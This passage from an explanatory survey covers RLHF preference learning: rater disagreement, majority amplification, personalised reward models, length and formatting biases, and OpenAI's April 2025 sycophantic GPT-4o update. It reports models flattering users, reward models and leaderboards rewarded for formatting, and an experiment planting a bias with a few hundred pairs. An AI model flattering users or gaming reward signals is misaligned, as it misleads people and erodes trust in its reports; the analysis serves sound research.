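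Raters disagreed about answers to "Pretend you are a postgresql server" because the request was underspecified. One answer described a database in the first person, while the other showed a database command prompt and asked what to do next. Response style divided raters when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on personal taste. In the refusals class, a user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One model declined, and the other responded with enthusiasm. In the errors class, a user asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a certain mathematical group. One answer named Pollard's rho algorithm, and the other named the sieve of Eratosthenes. Few raters could have known that neither algorithm finds a generator by itself.

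Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, rather than rater errors, cause most disagreement. Factors such as length, complexity and how raters read an unclear request influenced more than 75 per cent of the diverging pairs. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters. A rater who picked the shorter answer at random would look the same as one who firmly prefers short answers.

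### How reward models and LLM judges scored the contested pairs

A reward model could reflect disagreement by giving two contested answers similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley–Terry reward models with 8 billion parameters and measuring the probability each assigned to the answer it scored higher. For a model trained on majority votes, that probability averaged 79 per cent on MultiPref pairs where no rater opposed the majority and 80 per cent on diverging pairs.

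Training on each rater's label separately, instead of on the majority vote, lowered both figures, to 67 and 66 per cent. The reward model became less confident overall but still did not distinguish contested pairs from the rest. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, saw a similar loss of confidence when they reversed labels at random in four other datasets. With 30 per cent of labels reversed, reward models kept between 79 and 95 per cent of their peak accuracy, while their predicted probabilities moved towards one half. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it is a poor way for a developer to detect divided labels.

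LLM judges were about as decisive when raters disagreed as when they agreed. On MultiPref, a judge using a standard comparison prompt named a winner in 74 per cent of diverging pairs and 73 per cent of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often for diverging pairs, at 57 per cent against 65 per cent for agreed ones.

This matters to developers who want a model to ask about unclear requests. On a set of underspecified prompts, the judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to answers that asked for clarification. Both are reasonable responses to an ambiguous request, but a developer who relied on this judge would conclude that the model should avoid asking questions.

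### What pooling does to a 60–40 split

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer B, 40 per cent prefer answer A, and nobody is mistaken. The Bradley–Terry model fits this split by giving B a reward ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than A's. If the two answers start out equally likely and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of B by exp(ln 1.5/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The trained policy then gives B about 98 per cent of the time and A only about 2 per cent, although 40 per cent of raters preferred A.

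Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule for two answers. If a share p of raters prefers an answer y, the optimal policy under either RLHF or DPO satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the raters' vote shares to somewhere between the tenth and the hundredth power. With equal starting odds, the policy gives the majority's answer this often:

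| Raters preferring it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | nearly 100% |

These figures describe a policy trained to the optimum, and a policy stopped earlier would give the minority's preferred answer more often. The starting odds also matter, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) emphasises. If the reference policy gives A 99 times as often as B, then at β = 1 the trained policy gives B only 1.5 per cent of the time, even though 60 per cent of raters prefer it.

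Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the KL penalty into two terms, one that keeps the policy close to the reference policy and one that rewards variety. If the variety term has the right strength and the reference policy gives each answer equal probability, the trained policy gives each answer in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it. But this does not obviously serve users better. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer B, 40 per cent prefer A, and the system has no information about who is asking. Always giving B pleases 60 per cent of users, while giving B to a random 60 per cent and A to the rest pleases only 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Variety helps more when a user can try several answers, or when the question is political and a single answer would influence millions of people.

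Amplifying the majority is also useful when the minority labels are mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37 per cent of pairs in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, and that other researchers attribute much of this to random noise. In Slocum and colleagues' own experiments, a middle setting worked better than full proportionality. We cannot tell mistakes from differences in taste using the labels alone, so we cannot use them to determine how much amplification is right.

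### When the majority's favourite loses

With more than two answers, pooling raters' choices can reverse a majority preference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what instructions they had, or a passing mood. They proved that when raters compare all pairs of answers equally often and labels are unlimited, Bradley–Terry ranks the answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

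Suppose the same raters also rank a third answer, C. The 60 per cent who prefer B rank the answers B, A, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them A, C, B.

| | Share preferring it to the first alternative | Share preferring it to the second alternative | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% (over B) | 100% (over C) | 0.70 |
| B | 60% (over A) | 60% (over C) | 0.60 |
| C | 0% (over A) | 40% (over B) | 0.20 |

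After the developer adds another answer to the comparisons, A comes first, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed and 60 per cent of raters still prefer B to A. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to these shares put A about 0.3 ahead of B. At β = 0.1 with equal starting odds, the policy gives A about 95 per cent of the time, whereas it gave B 98 per cent of the time when raters compared only A and B.

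This also gives raters a reason to lie. If B's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to A, A's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and B would come first with 0.60. Paid outside raters have little reason to do this, but a product's users, or an organised group of them, might.

Comparisons also do not show how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80 per cent of users who do not need it and 10 to the other 20 per cent. Its average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so including it does more good than harm, but pooled comparisons favour leaving it out by four to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the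 average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Pooled comparisons do rank answers by average value when hidden context, such as family income, affects every answer in the same random way, which is roughly the assumption that disagreement is noise.

### How accurate a reward model can be

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, tested reward models on requests where taste matters more than correctness. They took 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where people compare anonymous chat models, keeping creative and everyday requests that did not call for technical accuracy. Two independent annotators checked 50 of these comparisons and found both answers acceptable in over 92 per cent.

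Seven reward models scored between 59 and 84 per cent on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly tests correctness. Their scores on the subjective requests fell in a narrower range, from 60 to 69 per cent. Two models almost 13 points apart on the benchmark were within a point of each other on the subjective requests. The benchmark was still some guide to performance on these requests, since the same three models scored highest on both.

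Jia and colleagues connect these low scores to studies in which people agree with each other on only 70 to 80 per cent of comparisons. It is tempting to treat agreement of 70 per cent as an accuracy ceiling of 70 per cent, but a reward model can do better than that. It only has to predict the more popular answer, whereas two raters can disagree because either of them holds the minority view. If a share r of raters takes the majority side on every pair, two random raters agree with probability

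$$r^2 + (1-r)^2$$

*TripScore* (2025), a paper on evaluating travel plans, uses a general form of this relation. If raters agree 70 per cent of the time, r is 0.82, so a reward model that always picked the majority's answer would match 82 per cent of individual labels.

In practice, some pairs divide raters more than others, which lowers the ceiling on how often a model can match their labels. If raters were unanimous on 40 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would agree 70 per cent of the time, and no model could match more than 70 per cent of their labels. Agreement of 70 per cent therefore puts the ceiling somewhere between 70 and 82 per cent, and agreement of 80 per cent puts it between 80 and 89. The best model in Jia and colleagues' test scored 69 per cent, just below the lowest of these figures. But the agreement rates come from other datasets, so the real ceiling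 for the requests in that test is unknown.

Small panels of raters can also make a ceiling look higher than it is. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between graphic designs, has five raters per pair. Its ceiling for a single rater, 74 per cent, is the average share of votes on the winning side. But five people voting by coin toss would average 69 per cent on this measure, because one side always gets at least three of the five votes.

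All these ceilings apply to a reward model whose input doesn't identify the rater. If the input did, the model could in principle predict both sides of a 60–40 split correctly.

### Predicting a range of rewards

One way to handle disagreement is to train a single reward model to predict how much raters' opinions of an answer vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this by training models to output a distribution of scores instead of one number. Unlike disagreement between the models in an ensemble, the spread of this distribution reflects differences between raters, so more labels should not make it disappear.

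One test of the idea used Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 per cent of the time. A distributional model that marked down answers with widely spread predicted scores did so 13 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model. Marking down these answers works well here because one side of the disagreement is about safety. It would work poorly for humour, because it would mark down any joke that some people love and others dislike.

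Zhang and colleagues found that this method did badly on ordinary disagreement, with only 53 per cent accuracy on MultiPref. Their version also predicts a mean and a variance for each answer, but it learns from more of what raters said. It counts a predicted difference of less than half a point between two answers as a tie, up to one and a half points as a slight preference, and anything more as a significant preference. Training matches the predicted share of each label to its share among the raters.

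The new reward model was as accurate as ordinary ones, at 66 per cent on MultiPref and 68 per cent on HelpSteer2. The researchers also tested how often it ranked a pair of answers that raters disagreed about as more divisive than a pair they agreed on. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Ordinary models scored 44 to 49 per cent, and the new one scored 62 and 58 per cent on the two datasets. A variant that predicts the spread of HelpSteer2's five-point scores reached 65 per cent.

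That is too unreliable for a developer to discard pairs automatically, but it may be good enough to choose which prompts a person should check. The researchers used the variant to pick the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge. Of these, 29 involved either a choice between complying and refusing or an unclear task.

### Personal and group reward models

A personal reward model also takes the user's identity, history or stated wishes as an input. Group models do the same for people with similar tastes, whose data can then be pooled. Scarce data is the main difficulty for both. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) began with 13,383 users of Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, and had 131 left after filtering for data suited to personalisation.

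Results since then have been disappointing. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs an answer that meets a particular user's stated needs with one that deliberately avoids them. Four personal or group methods scored between 49 and 68 per cent. Two of them beat a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data in two of the three subject areas, but none matched the best ordinary reward models, which reached 67 to 75 per cent without knowing anything about the user. The test was difficult for the personal methods because it has only one question per user. The losing answers were also somewhat less helpful in general, according to human checkers, which made the test easier for the ordinary models.

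*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) found that a reward model trained separately for each user did worse than a global one at choosing among drafts of product reviews. On another task, the global model did no better than choosing at random. A perfect judge would have chosen substantially better on these tasks, but neither model had learned to do so.

The best test with real people is Kirk, Liu and colleagues' *PRISM-X* (2026). The study invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chat answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a standard 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the second was the same model after DPO training on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third was trained on the same ratings and each rater's identity. It represented each person as a mixture of shared components, so that what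 it learned from one person could also apply to others with similar tastes. The fourth received a description of the person in its prompt.

People preferred both models trained on PRISM ratings to the other two, but the personal model was only marginally better than the pooled one. This may be partly because PRISM has only about 45 ratings per person, and tastes may have changed in two years. Pooled training can also adapt to users to some extent, because people who want different things often ask different questions.

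Describing the rater in the prompt did not help much by itself. Some prompts gave only details such as the participant's age, gender and employment, while others also included a profile drawn from that person's past ratings and conversations. The two kinds of description produced nearly the same results, and both did worse than training on pooled ratings.

### Cost, privacy and flattery

Personalisation also takes more computation to run. In PRISM-X, describing the user in the prompt took 38 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes, as using the fine-tuned models. The personal reward model in *P-GenRM* (2026) writes out an evaluation before giving each score, which makes it slower than a model that outputs a number directly. Personalisation also requires collecting enough labels from each user.

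A system can avoid asking for labels by inferring preferences from past conversations, but this is intrusive and the inferences are often wrong. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), people checked what language models had inferred about real users. One model inferred from a single translation request that a user was learning French. Another inference credited a user with five years of marketing experience, based on a fictional cover letter. When models wrote personalised answers using relevant facts about the user, people judged them no better than generic answers in 55 per cent of cases, although LLM judges widely rated them as better. In a small trial, adding a separate check on the inferences raised the share that people accepted from 58 to over 90 per cent.

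The benefit also differs between users. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, answers adapted to a user's profile won 63 per cent of comparisons for users who give a lot of feedback and 40 per cent for those who give none. Participants in PRISM-X preferred methods that ask people what they want to methods that infer it from their demographics, chat history or psychology. Asking is less intrusive, and it suits many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found in 2024, since users can easily say whether they want a short answer or what they meant by an unclear request.

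A more serious objection is that what users reward may be bad for them. Kirk and colleagues found that training on preferences made models more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, all traits that people rewarded in short conversations. This happened with both pooled and personal ratings, so personalisation did not create the problem, but it could remove a safeguard. When only a few raters like flattery, pooling lets the others outvote them. A reward model fitted to one of those few has no such check. However, pooling does not protect against a bias that most raters share.

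## Raters' liking for length, formatting and familiar text

More labels cancel out raters' independent mistakes, but not a bias that most raters share. If raters chose the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time, more labels would only teach the reward model that bias more accurately. Ensembles and fresh rounds of labelling have the same bias. Raters' shared biases include preferences for long answers, formatting such as bold text and lists, familiar wording, and agreement with the user. The preference for agreement played a part in a faulty ChatGPT update in 2025.

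### Longer answers

Early RLHF made models write longer answers, which researchers mostly dismissed as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference data, grouped answers from before and after training by length, and checked how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, a set of general questions with human labels, the rise within groups was only 2 per cent of the total, so nearly all the gain came from longer answers, which grew from 100 to 230 tokens on average. That share was 27 per cent on a set of conversations and 53 per cent on technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit.

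The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by length. On WebGPT, a panel of LLM judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary RLHF. Extra words alone do not explain this, because picking the longest of eight drafts gave longer answers than training on length did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48 per cent of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to make its answers more descriptive to make them longer.

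LLM judges also like length, and this distorted leaderboards. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares each model's answers with GPT-4's own. In April 2024 a 7-billion-parameter model appeared to beat GPT-4 there, a result that Lambert says did not hold up in real use. AlpacaEval's developers added a correction that predicts the judge's choice partly from the difference in length, then recalculates the win rate as if that difference were zero. In outline, if Δ is the difference in length,

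$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(q + c\,\Delta), \qquad \text{corrected win rate} = \sigma(q)$$

A model that wins 60 per cent of comparisons has q + cΔ ≈ 0.41. If the length term, cΔ, is 0.30, then q is about 0.11 and the corrected win rate is σ(0.11), or about 53 per cent. WildBench also added a length correction.

### Measuring the bias towards formatting

Correcting for length does not remove the credit an answer gets for bold text or bullet points. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared how often such features appeared in preferred and rejected answers. The data included about 50,000 choices by Chatbot Arena users and 170,000 by GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

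| | Users preferred | Users rejected | GPT-4 preferred | GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Contains bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Contains a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Contains emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Contains a link | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

These gaps could exaggerate the bias, because models that use more bold text may also write better answers. The researchers therefore removed each feature from answers that contained it, creating 200 pairs per feature that were otherwise identical. An unbiased judge should favour each version about equally. GPT-4 chose the bold version in 80 per cent of pairs, called 19 per cent a tie and chose the plain version in 1 per cent. With ties counted as half a win, it favoured emoji and links in 87 per cent of pairs each. Five of six open preference models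 favoured bold text, in 78 to 99 per cent of pairs.

The direction of the bias seems to come from the labels. One reward model favoured bold text in 96 per cent of pairs but emoji in only 15 per cent. In its training data, emoji were slightly more common in the rejected answers. After other developers retrained this model to remove several known biases, its preference for bold fell to 78 per cent, but its preference for lists rose from 69 to 84 per cent.

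Formatting can also outweigh content. Two models correctly answered about 148.5 metres when asked how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts with the sun 22 degrees above the horizon. GPT-4 preferred the answer with the more rigorous working until the researchers put parts of the other answer in bold.

The study's matched-pair test did not include people, so the evidence of bias is much stronger for LLM judges and reward models than for human raters. Some of the gap in the Arena data probably reflects real differences in quality.

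### Planting a bias with a few hundred pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested how little data it takes to create a bias. They started with about 70,000 preference pairs, removed every example that contained bold text or lists, and added a small number of matched pairs in which the formatted version always won. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture.

| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
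|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each row adds pairs for only one feature. The smallest addition is about 100 pairs and the largest about 500. The researchers say that some bias towards bold remained even with no biased pairs, but the result was 57.5 per cent on 200 test pairs, which is only just outside what chance would produce.

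A few hundred pairs can have this effect because the two answers in each pair differ only in format, so the reward model can fit the label only by rewarding the format. The rest of the data contained no formatted answers to offset this. The bias is therefore easier to produce in the experiment than in real preference data, where some well-formatted answers lose. Still, the experiment shows that a developer cannot judge the risk from the share of biased data alone.

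### How optimisation amplifies the bias

The researchers next used a reward model with both biases to choose among answers from a Llama 3 chat model. They had planted the biases with 0.7 per cent bold pairs and 1.4 per cent list pairs. With best-of-n sampling, the share of answers containing bold text rose from 42.8 per cent for a single draft to 51.9 per cent for the best of 256, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent. Both shares also rose under the reward model with no planted pairs, though generally by less.

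Training the policy had a larger effect. This time the researchers started from a model that rarely used bold text and compared three training methods, using the same number of prompts for each. Offline DPO trained once on answers from the starting model. Online DPO ran for three rounds, with the reward model labelling new answers from the current policy in each. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, also trained on the policy's own new answers.

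| | Bold | Lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length | School maths problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Online DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |

The formula for the optimal policy helps explain why repeated rounds matter so much. If bold text adds b to an answer's score, training multiplies the odds of a bold answer by exp(b/β). Each round of online DPO used the previous round's policy as its reference, so it multiplied the odds again. Suppose b is 0.15, meaning raters prefer the bold version only 54 times in 100, and β is 0.1. Each round then multiplies the odds by about 4.5, and the share of bold answers rises from 0.4 per cent to 1.6, 7 and 25 per cent over three rounds. The value of b is invented, but the pattern fits another of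 the study's findings. One online round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as offline DPO on 60,000, so adding rounds had more effect than adding prompts.

This can happen without anyone planting a bias. An earlier model, trained by online DPO from the same starting point with ordinary preference data, used bold text in 41.5 per cent of its answers.

The online DPO model's win rate more than tripled, while its maths score rose by less than 4 points and its coding score hardly changed. These results do not prove that the answers became worse. The higher win rate may partly reflect better answers and partly GPT-4's bias towards formatting, and the experiment does not separate the two.

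### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

Human votes can also reward a style that a developer has tuned for voters. In April 2025 Meta launched its Llama 4 Maverick model with a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, the second highest on the leaderboard. As Lambert recounts, the score belonged to "an experimental chat version", not to the model Meta released. The experimental version wrote long, relentlessly enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The released model, which had a more ordinary tone, later ranked far down the leaderboard. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, changed its policies in response.

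The two versions may have differed in ability as well as style, so the difference in rank does not measure the effect of style alone. It also cannot be used to identify which feature voters preferred. Emoji were barely more common in winning answers in the earlier Arena data, so length or enthusiasm may have mattered more. Ranking the released model removes the mismatch, but voters' tastes stay the same, so a developer could still release a model with the winning style.

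### Useful and exploited structure

Raters may sometimes be right to prefer longer or more formatted answers. Lambert argues that style is closely tied to content and has value of its own. After DPO, three open models kept the same facts but tended to begin with a definition and to use headings and numbered lists instead of unbroken prose. Starling Beta, another open model, climbed ten places on Chatbot Arena with longer answers that Lambert thinks helped raters. Singhal and colleagues also accept that a longer answer may be more informative.

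Statistical corrections cannot separate useful structure from structure that only serves to raise the score. Setting the length difference to zero removes credit for necessary explanation as well as for padding. The remedy that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested has a similar limitation. Their reward model is trained to predict raters' choices from the sum of two scores, one for quality and one for format. A penalty during training reduces the quality score's correlation with the number of bold words or list items, while the format score absorbs that correlation. Developers then discard the format score.

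This reduced the preference for bold from 89 to 50.5 per cent and for lists from 92.5 to 53 per cent, with little or no loss of accuracy on four groups of test questions. Deleting every pair with formatted answers removed 57 per cent of the data and lowered accuracy in all four groups. When the researchers used a corrected reward model to re-rank eight models from AlpacaEval, four Llama models fell by one to three places and the other four models rose. But if answers with lists are better on average, a quality score uncorrelated with lists will undervalue those answers.

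A better test would keep the words the same and change only the layout. Instead of asking readers which version they prefer, researchers could measure how quickly and accurately they find a fact or follow instructions. Useful structure should also depend on the request. Numbered steps help someone assembling a shelf. But in one example from *From Lists to Emojis*, the task was to categorise a headline, and both answers were "Arts & Culture". The winning answer was in bold, which cannot make a three-word answer easier to use. A reward model that gives bold text the same bonus for both requests has learned a shortcut. During training, a warning sign would be that lists keep becoming more common after readers' speed and accuracy have stopped improving.

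### Familiar wording

A preference for familiar wording is harder to spot than a preference for bold text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and text that is easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters therefore favour typical answers, even over equally good unusual ones. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, gives it. If that model is also the reference policy, the learned reward becomes

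$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where α is the strength of the bias. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β). The extra term contributes exp(α log π_ref/β), which equals π_ref raised to the power α/β, so

$$\pi^* \;\propto\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}/\beta} \cdot \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

Suppose three jokes are equally funny and the reference policy produces them 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the shares become 66, 24 and 11 per cent. If α is four times β, the exponent is 5, and the first joke's share rises to 92 per cent. Common answers displace rare ones even though the reward model correctly predicts which jokes raters prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the effect can therefore persist even with a perfectly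 estimated reward and more preference data.

To measure α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. They tested whether typicality predicted which answer raters had found more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 42 to 47 per cent higher odds of being rated more helpful. Some of this effect may reflect real quality, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a base model may well give clear prose a higher probability.

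The estimates also cannot be put directly into the formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For jokes of 20 tokens, an estimated α of 0.57 becomes 0.57/20, or about 0.03, in the formula. With β at 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.3, and a joke that was twice as common as another becomes 2.4 times as common. With β at 0.01, the exponent is about 3.9 and the ratio is 14. The measured bias could therefore cause a severe loss of variety when the KL penalty is weak, but only a mild one when it is stronger.

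### The same 25 jokes

Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times in early 2023 for their paper *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, using ten wordings and a new conversation each time. Over 90 per cent of the 1,008 jokes they received were the same 25 or slight rewordings of them, and all 25 were already circulating online. Four jokes made up about half the total. The most common, about a scarecrow that won an award for being "outstanding in his field", appeared 140 times. A joke that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything appeared 119 times.

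Typicality bias would produce this pattern, but the researchers could not examine the model before its preference training, and later evidence points to other causes as well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured variety in poems from successive versions of one 70-billion-parameter model, on a scale where 100 per cent means completely dissimilar. The score fell from 45 per cent for the base model to 21 per cent after training on example answers and 11 per cent after DPO, so more than half the variety had gone before preference training began. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows ten jokes from a model after ordinary training on example answers. Three were the atoms joke and four were about a chicken at a séance. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that such training can also make a model more varied than the text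 it is supposed to match.

Models can still produce the rarer jokes with verbalized sampling, which means prompting for several answers, each with an estimated probability. The most typical reply to a request for one joke is a famous joke, but a typical reply to a request for a range of jokes has to contain different ones. One model gave the same pun about a fork in the road all five times it was asked for a joke about cars. With verbalized sampling, it gave five different jokes. The researchers also ran a larger test, with 30 jokes on each of 100 topics, and scored variety on the same scale as for the poems.

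| | One joke per request | Five jokes per request | Five jokes with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 17% | 51% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 58% | 60% |
| OpenAI o3 | 49% | 64% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 63% | 66% |

Most of the improvement came from asking for five jokes, not from asking for probabilities. On a four-point scale, people rated the variety of another model's jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or slightly worse than, simply asking for all the answers at once.

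The probabilities made more difference for stories, where the ratings were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06. Given the opening "Without a goodbye", a model prompted normally wrote three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. With verbalized sampling, its stories were about an email from a departing friend, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song. The extra variety can come with lower quality. For GPT-4.1, an LLM judge's score for story quality fell from 59.7 to 54.5.

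Later models still repeat themselves when the request is vague. The forum post *What’s up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?* reports that o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, each answered a request for a funny joke with the same one about atoms. Each model then gave five more jokes on request, and only one of these appeared in two models' lists. A specific request leaves less room for a stock answer. In *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote a joke about a headline on the EU's attempt to regulate AI. GPT-5 joked about a website that asks visitors to prove they are not robots, and Gemini about killer robots that have to accept cookies before firing. These are single replies, so they do not show how often each model would repeat itself over a thousand requests.

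Researchers also disagree about how serious the wider problem is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) replies that the study had no human baseline and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have less in common. The reply does not settle whether models are unusually repetitive, but it finds that prompting reliably increases variety.

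Developers can also protect variety during training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that favours good but rare answers when selecting preference pairs, and another that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Both still require judging which unusual answers are good, which for jokes is a matter of taste.

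## The 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that praised nearly everything its users wrote. Lambert reproduces an exchange in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model answered "That's incredibly powerful". OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The blog post *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called that explanation "paper thin". The second, fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May.

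### Release and rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

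The previous version had the same fault to a lesser degree. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) draw on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. These included the late March version, which OpenAI had just restored. The company kept that version to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The April update was live for only a few days, so it cannot explain conversations that lasted weeks or months.

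### Thumbs-up as a reward

OpenAI trains each update with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

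OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish the weights, say what the primary signal measures, or report an experiment that removed one change at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff who examined the update blamed one factor, too much weight on the exchanges that users liked. Lambert suggests, as an intuition, that the thumbs signal overpowered the others because reinforcement learning favours whichever objective is easiest to improve.

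A small example shows how reweighting could have such a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1 higher. The weights on the two signals add up to one, the answers start out equally likely, and β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, is 0.1.

| Weight on thumbs | Candid answer's lead in total reward | How often the trained policy is candid |
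|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 88% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 62% |
| 0.4 | −0.10 | 27% |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 8% |

The numbers are invented, but the sharp turn near a weight of one third follows from the formula for the optimal policy. A developer could add a little user feedback with no visible harm, and then a small further increase could sharply change the model's behaviour.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also carries less information than a preference pair, because the user rates one answer without seeing an alternative. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan hasn't seen the criticism that might have been more useful. The person being flattered gives the rating, usually before acting on the advice.

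### What the tests measured

Before release, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked it. The small number of users who received the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it.

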